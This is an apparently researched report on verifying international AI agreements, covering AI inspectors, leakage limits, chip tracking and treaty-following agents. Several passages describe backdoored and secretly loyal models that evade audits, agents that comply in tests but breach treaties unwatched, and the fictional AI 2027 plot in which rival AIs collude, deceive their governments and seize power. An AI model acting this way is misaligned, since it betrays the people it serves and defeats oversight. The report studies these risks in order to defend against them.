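
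The host might try to prepare a set of detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the inspectors choose at random which set to use with which object. A host that cheats this way has a 50 per cent chance of escaping discovery in one test and about a 3 per cent chance in five.

This method answers only one precise question about an object. Cryptographic methods for data have a similar limit, because someone must first turn the question into an exact calculation. They can check whether particular jobs used more than a certain amount of computing, but not whether a research programme is a way round the treaty. An AI model could at least attempt to answer the second question.

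| | Cryptographic proof | AI inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it can answer | Those that an exact calculation can settle | Those that need reading and judgement |
| Why the answer should be right | Mathematical proof, under stated assumptions | The model's record on similar tasks |
| Why secrets should stay secret | Mathematical proof, under stated assumptions | Sealed hardware, limited outputs and deletion |
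| Main weakness | Costs grow quickly as the calculation gets more complicated | The model can make mistakes or be open to deception |

With existing methods, running an AI model under cryptographic protection takes hundreds of seconds per token, a piece of text about the length of a short word, according to *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026). In tests the paper cites, running a model in a trusted execution environment instead adds less than 7 per cent overhead.

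AI models are also poor substitutes for exact calculation. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small and now old model, to check solutions to a puzzle in which connected points must have different colours. It was right only 35 per cent of the time, but did better at writing a program to check the colours. An inspector could likewise write code for the parts of its job that have exact answers, and both states could examine the code before it ran.

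### How much the answers can give away

Each yes-or-no answer can reveal at most one bit of information, so a report of 20 answers can reveal at most 20 bits. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, contains 16 trillion bits, so nobody could smuggle out a useful part of it in 20 answers. The 20-bit limit holds even if someone has tampered with the inspector, provided that nothing except the answers gets out.

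The answers would usually reveal even less information. If both states are already 99 per cent sure that each answer will be "compliant", 20 answers reveal about 1.6 bits on average.

But a few bits can matter a lot if one side can choose the questions freely. Suppose a state wants to find a hidden missile base in a country of ten million square kilometres. It asks whether the base is in the northern half, then whether it is in the eastern half of that area, and so on. Twenty answers narrow the search to a square about three kilometres wide. The parties therefore have to control the subject of the questions as well as their number.

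Forethought's inspector would also state how confident it is. If it rates its confidence in each answer on a five-point scale, the most information it could reveal rises from 20 bits to about 66. A 500-word explanation would help the rival judge whether to believe the answers, but it could carry thousands of bits, so a milder trade-off between transparency and security remains.

Even the time an inspector takes to answer can leak information, since models take longer to write longer answers. Duddu and He address this by making the model always produce the same amount of text and then removing the padding.

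Leaks can also build up over repeated inspections. Twenty answers a day come to 7,300 bits a year, which is still less than a page of text. But Daley worries that a rival could combine a series of innocuous reports with satellite images, electricity use and hiring records to work out how often a laboratory runs large experiments. The rival could also store the reports and analyse them later with better AI. Daley warns that improvements in AI could therefore make states less willing to accept monitoring even as they make it more effective.

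### Ten false alarms for each violation

An inspector also has to avoid accusing states that have done nothing wrong. Suppose it checks 1,000 sites, one of which violates the agreement, and wrongly raises the alarm at 1 per cent of the other 999. That produces about ten false alarms. If it has a 90 per cent chance of catching the real violation, an alarm has only about an 8 per cent chance of being correct. Monthly inspections would produce about 120 false alarms a year.

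Coe and Vaynman observe that false alarms make a deal harder to sustain, because a state may face punishment even if it complies. False alarms also make cheating somewhat easier to hide, because the cheating state's rival will have learned that most alarms are false.

A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. If the two are equally accurate and the inspector reports a violation only when both checks find one, the expected number of false alarms falls from ten to 0.1, while the chance of catching the real violation falls from 90 to 81 per cent. An alarm is then about 89 per cent likely to be correct.

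Running the same model twice on the same records would not achieve this, because a legal but unusual site would probably look suspicious both times. The second check should use different evidence, such as a visit or a count of the chips, but that gives the other side more access. Forethought suggests that a related system for monitoring public institutions let the accused respond by giving the AI more data. If an accused state could do this before its rival heard of the alarm, many false alarms would stay private, though a real violator would also have time to prepare an excuse.

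### What there would be to inspect

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews ways to check where AI chips are, whether known chips are carrying out a large training run, and what the resulting models can do. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras almost immediately. Other methods need new hardware. For example, the time a chip takes to respond to signals from servers around the world could show roughly where it is, but only if its owner could not extract the secret key that identifies it.

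An AI inspector would add to these methods, not replace them:

| Subject | Other methods | What an AI inspector could add |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Physical counts, cameras, location signals | Compare the count with records of purchases, deliveries and repairs |
| Training runs | Job logs, re-running a sample, limits on data links between chips | Judge whether many separate jobs belong to one large run |
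| Research | Interviews and whistleblowers | Read notes and experiment logs for signs of banned work |
| Finished models | Tests on protected hardware | Run tests that need judgement, without showing either side the other's secrets |

Re-running a small sample of jobs can be an effective check. If a state hides a banned training run behind 300 false entries in its logs, and verifiers re-run a random 1 per cent of all entries, they have about a 95 per cent chance of selecting at least one false one. The verifiers would need to re-run the jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, which does not exist yet. Limits on data links between chips are meant to prevent training while still letting the chips answer users' questions, because training a model together requires chips to exchange far more data.

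Research logs may become more important as these physical methods become less informative. Daley points out that better algorithms could let a state stay under a computing limit and still build the kind of model the limit was supposed to prevent. Models can also gain abilities by using more computing when they answer questions, without a new training run. An inspector that understood the research behind such advances might detect it where cameras and power meters would miss it.

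The inspecting side has secrets too. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) gives the example of a test that may itself contain dangerous knowledge because it checks whether a model knows how to make biological weapons. A state that saw the test in advance could also prepare its model to pass. The sealed environment would therefore have to hide the tests from the inspected state as well as hiding the model from the inspectors.

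### What exists so far

Harack says that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated part of this process. They showed how organisations could jointly inspect a piece of code, then run it on private data from several of them without revealing the data. The approach relies on confidential computing, a commercial technology that protects data while a computer is using it. Recent Nvidia chips support it. Harack believes the technology is good enough for ordinary commercial models but that it would be foolhardy to rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China.

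For state secrets, he proposes a stronger design. While a data centre runs, its hardware produces cryptographic commitments, short digital fingerprints that would no longer match if anyone altered the centre's records. The state later brings the records to a highly secure data centre that both sides oversee. The fingerprints show whether the records have been altered, and agreed software checks the records against the treaty.

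Duddu and He have built a small working version of the sealed environment that Shumailov and colleagues described. It runs language models on an Nvidia H100 chip in confidential-computing mode. They trained the models to resist attempts to extract secrets, and added a second model that checks each answer and has it rewritten if it reveals a secret. They report negligible leakage and a drop of less than 6 percentage points in scores on unrelated tests.

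This evidence about keeping secrets is encouraging but limited. The models were small, and the secrets were details, such as names in public texts, that the researchers had labelled in advance. A foreign ministry could not label everything an enemy might find useful. Duddu and He also did not study attacks on the hardware, which a hostile state might attempt. Daley mentions a separate study that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but it did not test a complete system against a hostile state either.

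Many other components are still proposals. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research and development. The 2026 *Summary* from MIRI, where they work, adds that AI capabilities are still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. An inspector could therefore run an approved test perfectly and still fail to discover what a model can do.

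### When the data is false or incomplete

The main unsolved problem is how an inspector can know that it has seen the real data, and all of it. Deleting the data and limiting the answers protect the inspected state's secrets, but they don't stop that state from supplying false or incomplete data. The warhead test has the same weakness, because it shows only that two objects match. Someone still has to make sure the reference warhead is real, for instance by picking it at random from a deployed missile.

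Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failures in the strongest systems for verifying nuclear agreements. But an earlier system, which focused on facilities that states had declared, repeatedly missed secret ones. Even a highly capable AI inspector could make the same mistake if it read only what a government gave it.

Digital fingerprints can show that nobody has changed a record since it was made, but not that the record was true or that no others exist. Inspectors can find some gaps by comparing the logs with the hardware. If they have counted 10,000 chips at a site, those chips could have supplied 7.2 million chip-hours of computing in 30 days. If the logs account for only 6.5 million, the state has to explain the rest. This works only for chips that the inspectors know about, which is why Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking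 chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for hidden data centres.

An inspector can also check whether different kinds of records agree. An invented research project would need plausible messages, code, failed experiments and expenses, all consistent with one another and with the electricity bill. Faking all of this used to require many people, any of whom might reveal the deception. AI makes convincing records easier to produce, and Forethought acknowledges that verification becomes substantially harder when an institution is manipulating its data. Nobody has shown whether AI will be better at forging such records or at detecting the forgeries.

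The state under inspection may also gain an advantage from examining the inspector beforehand. Both sides need to do this before they can trust it, but Shumailov and colleagues warn that anyone with a copy of a model can look for inputs that fool it. A state could privately test false records on its copy until they passed. Changing the questions or the model would make this harder, but both sides would have to approve the inspector again after each change.

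Sealing the inspector in also makes deception easier, because the inspector cannot look outside to check whether the records match the world. One remedy is to let outside information in without letting secrets out. Baker notes that nuclear inspectors learn about suspicious sites partly through tips from national intelligence agencies. Agencies hold some tips back to protect their sources. If a rival could load its secret intelligence into the sealed environment, the inspector could compare it with the other state's records without showing either side what the other knew. The agreement would have to limit how often a state could do this, because a state could otherwise submit guesses and learn from the inspector's answers which were right.

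Forethought suggests starting smaller, by building a system that tries to tell a real environment from a counterfeit one and measuring how often it succeeds. It also suggests early uses in legal and financial audits. These would be better practice than most low-stakes trials, because companies under audit sometimes have a reason to hide things, and investigators may later discover what was missing. Whistleblowers and interviews would remain useful, since they can reveal work that was never recorded.

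None of this would produce certainty, so governments would have to decide how much doubt to accept. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty that the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that would have required inspectors.

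## Building one AI that two rival states both trust

An AI inspector that reads confidential records and reports only agreed findings is useless unless both states trust it. Suppose the United States and China put one such system in charge of checking both countries' data centres. American officials would worry that it overlooked Chinese violations or leaked American secrets, and Chinese officials would worry about the reverse. A shared mediator would raise similar suspicions. Before relying on either, each side would need to believe four things:

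| What each side must believe | Evidence that could support it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The builders trained the model as they declared | Training logs, and repeats of randomly chosen steps | Someone may have altered the data or code before the logged work began |
| Nobody gave it a hidden loyalty | Audits of its behaviour and internal workings | The loyalty may appear only in situations the auditors did not try |
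| The running copy is the agreed one | A digital fingerprint that both sides compare with their approved copy | A compromised computer may report a false fingerprint |
| The hardware is honest | Joint design, and close examination of finished chips | A few altered chips may escape the sample |

The third belief is the easiest to support, because any change to the model would change its fingerprint. But a computer has to calculate that fingerprint, so the check is only as trustworthy as the hardware. The second belief is the hardest to support, because the right model can favour one side even when it runs on hardware that nobody has tampered with.

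### What audits can find

A hidden loyalty is a disposition deliberately placed in an AI system to serve someone other than its apparent principals. Even a slight one could be valuable to whoever it serves. In the earlier dispute over a prize worth 100, any deal that gave A between 50 and 70 was better for both states than war. A mediator secretly loyal to A could propose giving A 69 every time. B would accept, because the remaining 31 is better than the 30 it expects from fighting, and it might never learn that A would have settled for much less.

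The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* says a hostile state could be one beneficiary of such loyalties. It reports that researchers can already train openly available models to have secret loyalties that audits of their outward behaviour miss. It also mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

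A related flaw is a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger. If one input in a trillion activates the backdoor, a million random tests have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) can give it a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing will reveal. For some training methods, even someone who can examine the entire model and its training data cannot detect the backdoor. A clean test therefore cannot prove that a model has no backdoor, though the result does not show that every backdoor in a language model is undetectable.

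A newer paper, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. It shows that a defender with full access to the model can reconstruct the backdoor's trigger condition, using no more labelled examples than the attacker did. But the defender needs examples that set off the backdoor, and two governments vetting a new inspector might have none. The result also doesn't cover attackers who can influence the model in other ways.

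In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well current methods find hidden behaviours in language models. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what it was hiding. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best additional tool raised this to 58 per cent. On the hardest group of models, the average across all tools was 22.2 per cent, and no tool improved much on conversation. Tools that examine a model's internal workings did worse overall than the best ways of questioning it.

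Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a shared inspector has a hidden loyalty. If an audit would find the loyalty 58 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result reduces that chance to about 4.5 per cent. If the audit would find it only 22 per cent of the time, a clean result reduces the chance only to about 8 per cent.

Real audits could do better or worse. The investigator ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might find more. But Sheshadri and colleagues caution that their models may be easier to audit than ones whose behaviour emerged less directly, and an intelligence service would presumably try harder to escape detection. Every model in the set had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the investigator would report one in a model that has none.

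A hidden loyalty has to favour somebody, which helps auditors because the United States and China would each know whose interests to ask about first. Guarding the training process may be more effective than searching the finished model. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that an outsider who wants to plant a loyalty has to get into that process, where developers can restrict access, require several people to approve each change and keep logs. Between rival states, however, the main suspect may be whoever runs the training rather than an outsider.

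### Whose inspectors?

Arms control negotiators have long had to decide whose inspectors to use. A database at Uppsala University covers 99 verification mechanisms in some thirty treaties from 1959 to 2015. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) found that 58 of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors. In multilateral treaties, the parties' own inspectors handled only 53 per cent of mechanisms, bodies created by the treaty 26 per cent, and existing organisations 21 per cent.

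*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Under this bilateral arrangement, neither government had to trust a neutral body or the other side's staff.

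Part of the difference arises because mutual inspection requires many more arrangements as the number of states grows. Two states need only two arrangements, with each inspecting the other, but twenty states would need 380. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that findings from a neutral body are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. Institutions ran only 21 per cent of all mechanisms in the data but carried out 9 of the 13 challenge inspections, which investigate suspected violations. This may partly reflect the kinds of treaty that allow such inspections.

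If a US–China agreement followed this pattern, each country would inspect the other with its own people and equipment, and an institution would become more useful if other states joined. A single AI system that both sides trusted would depart from past practice. The evidence is weaker than 58 out of 61 sounds because one treaty can contain several mechanisms, so these were not 61 independent decisions. The data also record what states accepted, which may not be what worked best.

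The closest AI equivalent of Votkinsk would be for each state to bring its own AI inspector. Each government would have much less reason to fear a hidden loyalty in a system it had built itself. But the two inspectors could disagree. If a finding needs the agreement of both, the violator's AI can block it. If it needs only one, either state can make false accusations. Each state would also have to let its rival's AI read its secrets, which it would accept only if something prevented the AI from sending them to the rival.

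A third party could instead supply one AI for both sides. States might suspect that the third party was biased or infiltrated, as they might with a human monitor, and it would also need to be able to build a very good model. If it started from an American or Chinese model, its AI might inherit a flaw planted in that model. If it started from scratch, it would probably end up with a weaker system that either country's best AI could fool.

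The agency would also struggle to hire people who could check the result. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the main nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They also note that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so the agency would have to keep revising its methods.

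### Building it together in the open

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union jointly developed ways to verify nuclear agreements. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries flew unarmed surveillance planes with certified sensors of a fixed resolution over one another's territory. The observed country could inspect the plane before the flight or insist on supplying its own.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, conclude that verification is one of the less risky subjects for joint research, because it mostly confirms claims about AI systems without making them more capable. But they warn that a participant could insert a "verification backdoor" that later lets it fake compliance. They therefore propose developing the technology in public and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw.

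Public inspection suits ordinary software, which experts can read line by line. It reveals less about an AI model, because nobody can yet tell from the billions of numbers inside a model whether it favors one side. Publishing the model would also help people search for inputs that fool the AI inspector. Openness is more useful during training. If American and Chinese engineers both had to approve the data, the code and every change, each side would guard against tampering by the other. They would have to do this from the beginning, because supervising only the final stage together would not remove a flaw already in the model.

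Joint training would also share knowledge about building AI, and Bucknall and colleagues expect a leading state to resist cooperation that helps its rival catch up. The two governments might therefore agree to build only a model well behind the frontier. Such a model would be easier to deceive.

Hardware raises similar problems. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss AI chips with a built-in security processor that could prove how a chip was being used. They consider three ways to make such a processor trustworthy: vetting an existing design, designing a new one jointly, or combining parts from rival blocs. Existing commercial designs are rarely secure enough, and vetting one can miss a subtle weakness. For instance, some people suspect that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards.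 In a joint design, each side could make the other justify every choice.

If the two blocs could not work together that closely, each could make its own security processor to the same specification. Every chip would contain both processors and lock itself if their outputs differed, so a backdoor in one would not be enough to compromise the chip. This works because processors without backdoors should produce identical outputs. AI inspectors have to interpret what they read, so even honest ones would often disagree, and a system that shut down whenever they did might hardly ever run.

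Both sides would still have to check the factories. If they examined one finished chip in every 1,000, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered chips, but only a 0.1 per cent chance of detecting the tampering if just one chip had been altered. Aarne and Petrie note that a single compromised device may be enough to extract a powerful model. They suggest distributing chips at random, so that an attacker could not direct altered ones to a particular data centre.

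### A boundary made of glass

A 2026 proposal known as the Glass Perimeter tries to avoid the need for shared chips altogether. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, sets out the design, in which each state relies on computers that it trusts and its rival need not. Suppose China hosts a data centre and the United States inspects it:

1. Optical splitters copy the light signals that carry data into and out of the building. A splitter contains no electronics, so both sides can examine it and confirm that it does nothing else.
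2. An American computer inside the building turns each slice of the copied traffic into a digital fingerprint. China checks the fingerprints before they leave, and the traffic itself stays inside.
3. China stores the original data. The United States later picks slices at random to examine.
4. China brings those slices, with the model that produced them, into a sealed room at the site. Each country's own computer repeats the calculation there.
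5. If the results match the fingerprints and the treaty allowed the work, only a short signed verdict leaves the room.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* claims that the only parts of this system both sides must trust are simple analogue components that both can inspect. By contrast, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a scheme that needs special hardware and a data centre that both sides have verified, and estimates that states could build it within a few years with a serious effort.

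A fairly small number of random checks can limit large-scale cheating. If 300 checks find nothing wrong, the United States can be 95 per cent confident that less than 1 per cent of the traffic breaks the rules. After 10,000 clean checks, the limit is about 0.03 per cent. These percentages are the same for a data centre of any size, but more violations could go undetected in a larger one. In a centre that produces 100 million answers a day, 0.03 per cent is 30,000 answers.

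A physical boundary can help show that the agreed model is running and that nobody has changed its outputs, but it can't show that the model is loyal. If a shared inspector has a backdoor that makes it overlook a violation, repeating the calculation will give the same false answer, and every fingerprint will still match.

The boundary may be more useful for letting each state safely bring its own AI. An American AI could inspect Chinese records in the sealed room without China having to trust it, because only a verdict in an agreed form could leave. China could run its own AI on the same evidence. If the two AIs reached different verdicts, the agreement could call for a neutral party to examine the evidence in the room or for human inspectors to visit. Someone would still have to settle the dispute, but neither state would have handed over its secrets first.

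This wouldn't work as well for a mediator, which has to send long proposals instead of short verdicts. Each state could have its own AI examine a proposal before accepting it, but that would not reveal whether the mediator had withheld a better one.

Cankaya calls the system overview a working draft and asks specialists to point out its mistakes. The design was mainly meant for models answering users' questions. Training is harder to check because the chips constantly exchange data and may run for long periods between saved results. The two computers would also have to repeat a calculation exactly for the fingerprints to match. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) develops the method for recording a data centre's traffic. Such a record would not reveal a secret data centre that had no splitters.

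### When the AIs write the treaty

In both endings of *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about the development of superintelligence, AI systems broker a treaty between the United States and China that depends on a jointly designed AI called Consensus-1. The scenario shows how two states could verify a shared AI carefully and still be wrong to trust it, but it isn't evidence about present-day mediators because its AI systems are far more capable than existing ones.

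In the first ending, the United States and China each have an AI with goals of its own, and the two AIs secretly agree to support each other against humans. After an arms build-up, they propose that a successor, Consensus-1, replace them both, with the stated purpose of helping both countries flourish. The old AIs design Consensus-1 and its hardware together, and the two countries replace their chips under international monitoring. Consensus-1 inherits its designers' goals and later kills most of humanity.

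The monitors in this scenario may have made no mistakes. The agreed model is running on the agreed hardware, but both governments approved a design from AI systems whose loyalties they had misjudged. Letting each government bring its own AI does not prevent this, because the two AIs have more in common with each other than with the governments they represent.

In the second ending, the American AI is aligned and suspects that the Chinese AI is only pretending to be. American diplomats offer to prove the deception if China shares the model, but China suspects a trick. The diplomats then offer tests that China can run in its own data centres. The Chinese AI passes, and the Americans suggest that it may have sabotaged the tests.

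The Chinese AI then secretly offers the American one a deal in which the American AI gets most of the resources in space and the Chinese AI gets the rest. They write a public treaty as a decoy, and Consensus-1 will enforce both the decoy and the real agreement. The American AI tells the White House everything, while the Chinese AI tells Beijing only about the decoy. Two years later, China's government falls in a coup that the AIs had planned. Consensus-1 serves misaligned AIs on both sides in the first ending, but in the second it also serves the United States at China's expense.

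In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen finds cooperation between the rival AIs in the first ending implausible because their power is so unequal and negotiation would be difficult. Unequal power alone need not prevent a deal. In Fearon's model, it changes who gets more, but there are still deals that both sides prefer to fighting. A bigger obstacle is that the weaker AI needs some assurance that the stronger one will keep its promise. The scenario provides this by having the two AIs design Consensus-1 as a shared system. This assumes that they can check it for hidden loyalties, which people do not yet know how to do reliably.

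To help guard against such an outcome, governments could refuse to let the AIs under suspicion design their own successor, and have people and older, better-understood systems supervise the work instead. They would also need to control the computers that run the tests. In the story, China uses older models to test its AI, but by then the AI may already be in charge of security at the data centres where the tests run.

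## Treaty-following AI and the problem of broken promises

Two rival states could build a shared AI that both trust and still refuse to sign a treaty, because each expects the other to break it once doing so is to its advantage. Inspection can show that a state is complying today, but not that it will still comply after the balance of power has changed.

### A war with nothing hidden

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell explains how a coming shift in power can lead to war even when neither side has secrets. Suppose states A and B divide 100 in each of three periods. They can fight at the start of any period. War reduces each side's payoff by 10, and the winner takes everything from then on. B has a 50 per cent chance of winning in the first period but only 10 per cent afterwards.

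If B attacks at once, it has an even chance of winning all 300, so it expects 0.5 × 300 − 10 = 140. To prevent this, A can give B the entire 100 in the first period. But after that, A can expect 0.9 × 200 − 10 = 170 from fighting over the remaining 200, so it will leave B no more than 30. B can count on at most 130 from peace, so it attacks.

A also expects 140 from this war and would prefer to avoid it. If B got 145 over the three periods and A got 155, both would be better off, and A might sincerely offer that split. But in the second period A would still owe B 45, and attacking would bring A 170 instead of the 155 it gets by keeping its promise. B can work this out in advance, so it won't rely on the offer.

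The gap between 130 and 140 is small, so a fairly weak commitment would close it. A could accept a penalty of 10 for attacking later, or give up enough military advantage to lower its later chance of winning from 90 to 85 per cent. But advanced AI might make the future far more valuable. The last column shows what happens if the prize grows to 1,000 in each of the last two periods.

| | Later prizes of 100 | Later prizes of 1,000 |
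|---|---|---|
| What B expects from fighting now | 140 | 1,040 |
| The most B can count on in peace | 130 | 310 |
| Smallest penalty for a later attack that allows peace | 10 | 730 |
| Or: highest later chance of winning A can keep | 85% | about 53% |

With the larger prizes, A would have to accept an enormous penalty or give up nearly all of its new advantage.

### A state about to gain decisive AI

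*Demonstrating Restraint* considers a version of this problem in which rivals fear that AI will give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way in every area of power indefinitely. Such an advantage may be impossible, because the United States would have to reduce the damage from any retaliation to a tolerable level, but rivals act on what they fear. They may also fail to distinguish between companies and the state, as Chinese military researchers did when they linked the abilities of Google DeepMind, the developer of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, to American state power.

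A government's behaviour while others can resist it is weak evidence of how it would behave once they can't. Its intentions may also change, because officials leave office and those who stay may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. In the paper's model, B attacks if the chance of such a change exceeds what B would lose in a preventive war divided by what it would lose by being overpowered. If those losses are 10 and 200, B attacks when the chance is above 5 per cent.

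That standard is demanding if B is sure the advantage is coming. But B may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, and that the United States would use it to overpower others. Suppose B thinks the first two are each 50 per cent likely and the third is 30 per cent likely, given the first two. The overall risk is 7.5 per cent, and B attacks. If reassurance halves B's estimate of the third, the risk falls to 3.75 per cent and B does not attack. This is why *Demonstrating Restraint* concludes that credible restraint is difficult in the hardest case but considerably more feasible under realistic uncertainty.

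### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

A government can make a promise more credible by building it into the AI systems that would have to carry out any breach. Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) propose this in *Treaty-Following AI*, which the Institute for Law and AI published. A treaty-following agent obeys its government unless doing so would breach a named treaty.

Maas and Olasunkanmi worry about AI agents that are not required to follow treaties. An agent that cared only about its government's interests might break a treaty without orders, and other states couldn't tell whether anyone had ordered it. Human officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders, leak them to the press or fear prosecution, but an AI agent might do none of these things. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which machine agents complied with requests to cheat much more often than human agents. Even a government that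 meant to keep its promises would therefore struggle to prove that it meant to.

The simplest design uses a model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. Suppose a treaty bans attacks on either side's electricity grid, and an official tells an agent to map a foreign power company's network. The agent would work roughly as follows:

1. It notices that the task might conflict with the treaty.
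2. It finds the relevant clause and considers what the clause could mean, such as whether "attack" includes preparing for one.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other applicable law or the rulings of a body that the treaty names.
4. It estimates the chance that mapping the network would be a breach, and compares this with the legal risk the treaty allows.
5. It carries out the task or refuses, and if it refuses, it may suggest a lawful alternative.

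A full legal analysis before every action would be slow and expensive, so agents could save it for doubtful cases and reuse the reasoning from earlier, similar cases. Since AI systems can read very long documents, negotiators could write far more detailed treaties, with separate rules for individual military bases or data centres and others that apply only if a particular technology appears. But Maas and Olasunkanmi caution that governments may lack the time or will to negotiate such texts, and that longer texts can contain more contradictions.

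A sophisticated agent might also try to avoid a treaty's obligations by reasoning that treaties bind states and it is not a state. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that the treaty should expressly name the agents it covers and make governments responsible for the agents' actions. They argue that the existing law of state responsibility could support this without making AI agents legal persons, though they acknowledge that some lawyers disagree.

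### Who decides what the treaty means

Each agent initially interprets the treaty for itself. It could follow the rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which words take their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The parties' later agreements and conduct also count, and negotiating records can help if the meaning is still unclear. The United States hasn't ratified the convention but accepts these rules as customary law. The agent's interpretation would govern only its own behaviour, and Maas and Olasunkanmi want independent human experts to keep the final say.

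Many treaty clauses have more than one defensible meaning. Government lawyers already tend to choose the one that suits their side, and Maas and Olasunkanmi think a state is unlikely to deploy agents that ignore the state's own interests entirely. Each side's agents might then interpret the same treaty slightly differently. The parties could tolerate minor differences, but in an AI race a generous interpretation of "research" or "training" might give one side a large advantage.

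Current AI systems have mixed legal abilities. At the 2025 Jessup competition, an international contest in which law students argue an imaginary case, judges gave anonymous AI-written submissions average to superior scores but found their substantive analysis weak. In another experiment, legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could correctly describe how to identify customary law but hadn't used that method to reach their answers, relying partly on unsuitable sources such as reports from non-profits.

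An agent's written reasoning may not reliably show how it decides. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that the parties could instead test agents on many cases until both sides accept the answers. But an agent might follow the treaty during tests and break it when it believes nobody is watching. Maas and Olasunkanmi consider today's agents too brittle and unreliable to use directly in such a scheme.

A government might also tamper with the evidence of what a treaty means. States' later conduct affects that meaning, so the government could flood the internet with false accounts of how they apply the treaty. The Pravda network, a group of websites and social media accounts, set a precedent by publishing up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence language models. In one set of tests, leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims at least a third of the time. As a defence,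 the parties to a treaty could restrict their agents to authenticated records.

### How a rival could know

Each government could publish the instructions it gives its agents, but its rival would still have to confirm that the agents in use had received those instructions and that nobody had changed them since. Maas and Olasunkanmi recognise this as a new verification problem, which adds to the difficulty of proving how a model was trained. *Demonstrating Restraint* adds that anyone with a full copy of a model can cheaply remove its trained refusals of certain requests. Each government would also have to show that it was not hiding other powerful AI systems.

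Aarne and Petrie discuss chips with built-in security processors, which might eventually help because they could also support claims about what a chip will do in future. The technology may still need several years of development.

Some breaches would be much easier to notice than others. If the treaty requires A's agents to send B a regular share of the benefits from AI, B will soon notice a missing payment. If it bans cyberattacks, B may notice an attack but be unable to prove who was responsible. If it bans agents from automating AI research inside A's own networks, a breach could go unnoticed for much longer, perhaps until it was too late for B to respond.

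Even reliable agents can't fully bind the government that owns them. The government could withdraw from the treaty, retrain the agents, or give the forbidden job to soldiers or older software. Maas and Olasunkanmi leave open when a treaty should allow withdrawal. Treaty-following AI would therefore probably make breaking a promise slower and harder, but not impossible. That could be enough in the example with later prizes of 100, where A only has to lower its chance of winning from 90 to 85 per cent. It would probably not be enough with prizes of 1,000, unless nearly all of A's new power depended on agents that would refuse to attack.

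### Deposits and locks

*Demonstrating Restraint* looks for other ways to make a leading state's promise credible. Costly gestures usually help a state show its intentions, but here an aggressive government has a strong incentive to copy them. It gains more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war, because it plans to overpower its rival later. Money that a state spends now, or will have to spend whatever it does, therefore doesn't reveal its intentions.

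A penalty that applies only if a government breaks its promise can deter it from doing so. In the model, restrained and aggressive governments both hold back if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from overpowering the rival. The rival never learns which kind it faces, but it no longer needs to know. A damaged reputation is probably too small a penalty. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit, and a dominant state could ignore foreign opinion.

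A deposit is more concrete. The United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. But a deposit that looks large today might be trivial to an economy transformed by AI, as with the jump from 10 to 730 in the earlier table. An aggressive United States might also try to take the chips back by force, though it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

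States could also put locks on weapons. An "active shield" is a weapon that can fire only after its owner has come under attack. A rival would need to know that most of the arsenal worked this way and that nobody was building replacements without the lock. Both sides would also have reason to fool the sensors. The owner could fake an attack to unlock its weapons, and the rival could hide a real one to keep them locked. The lock is simpler for a missile that disables itself over certain territory, because it depends only on the missile's location.

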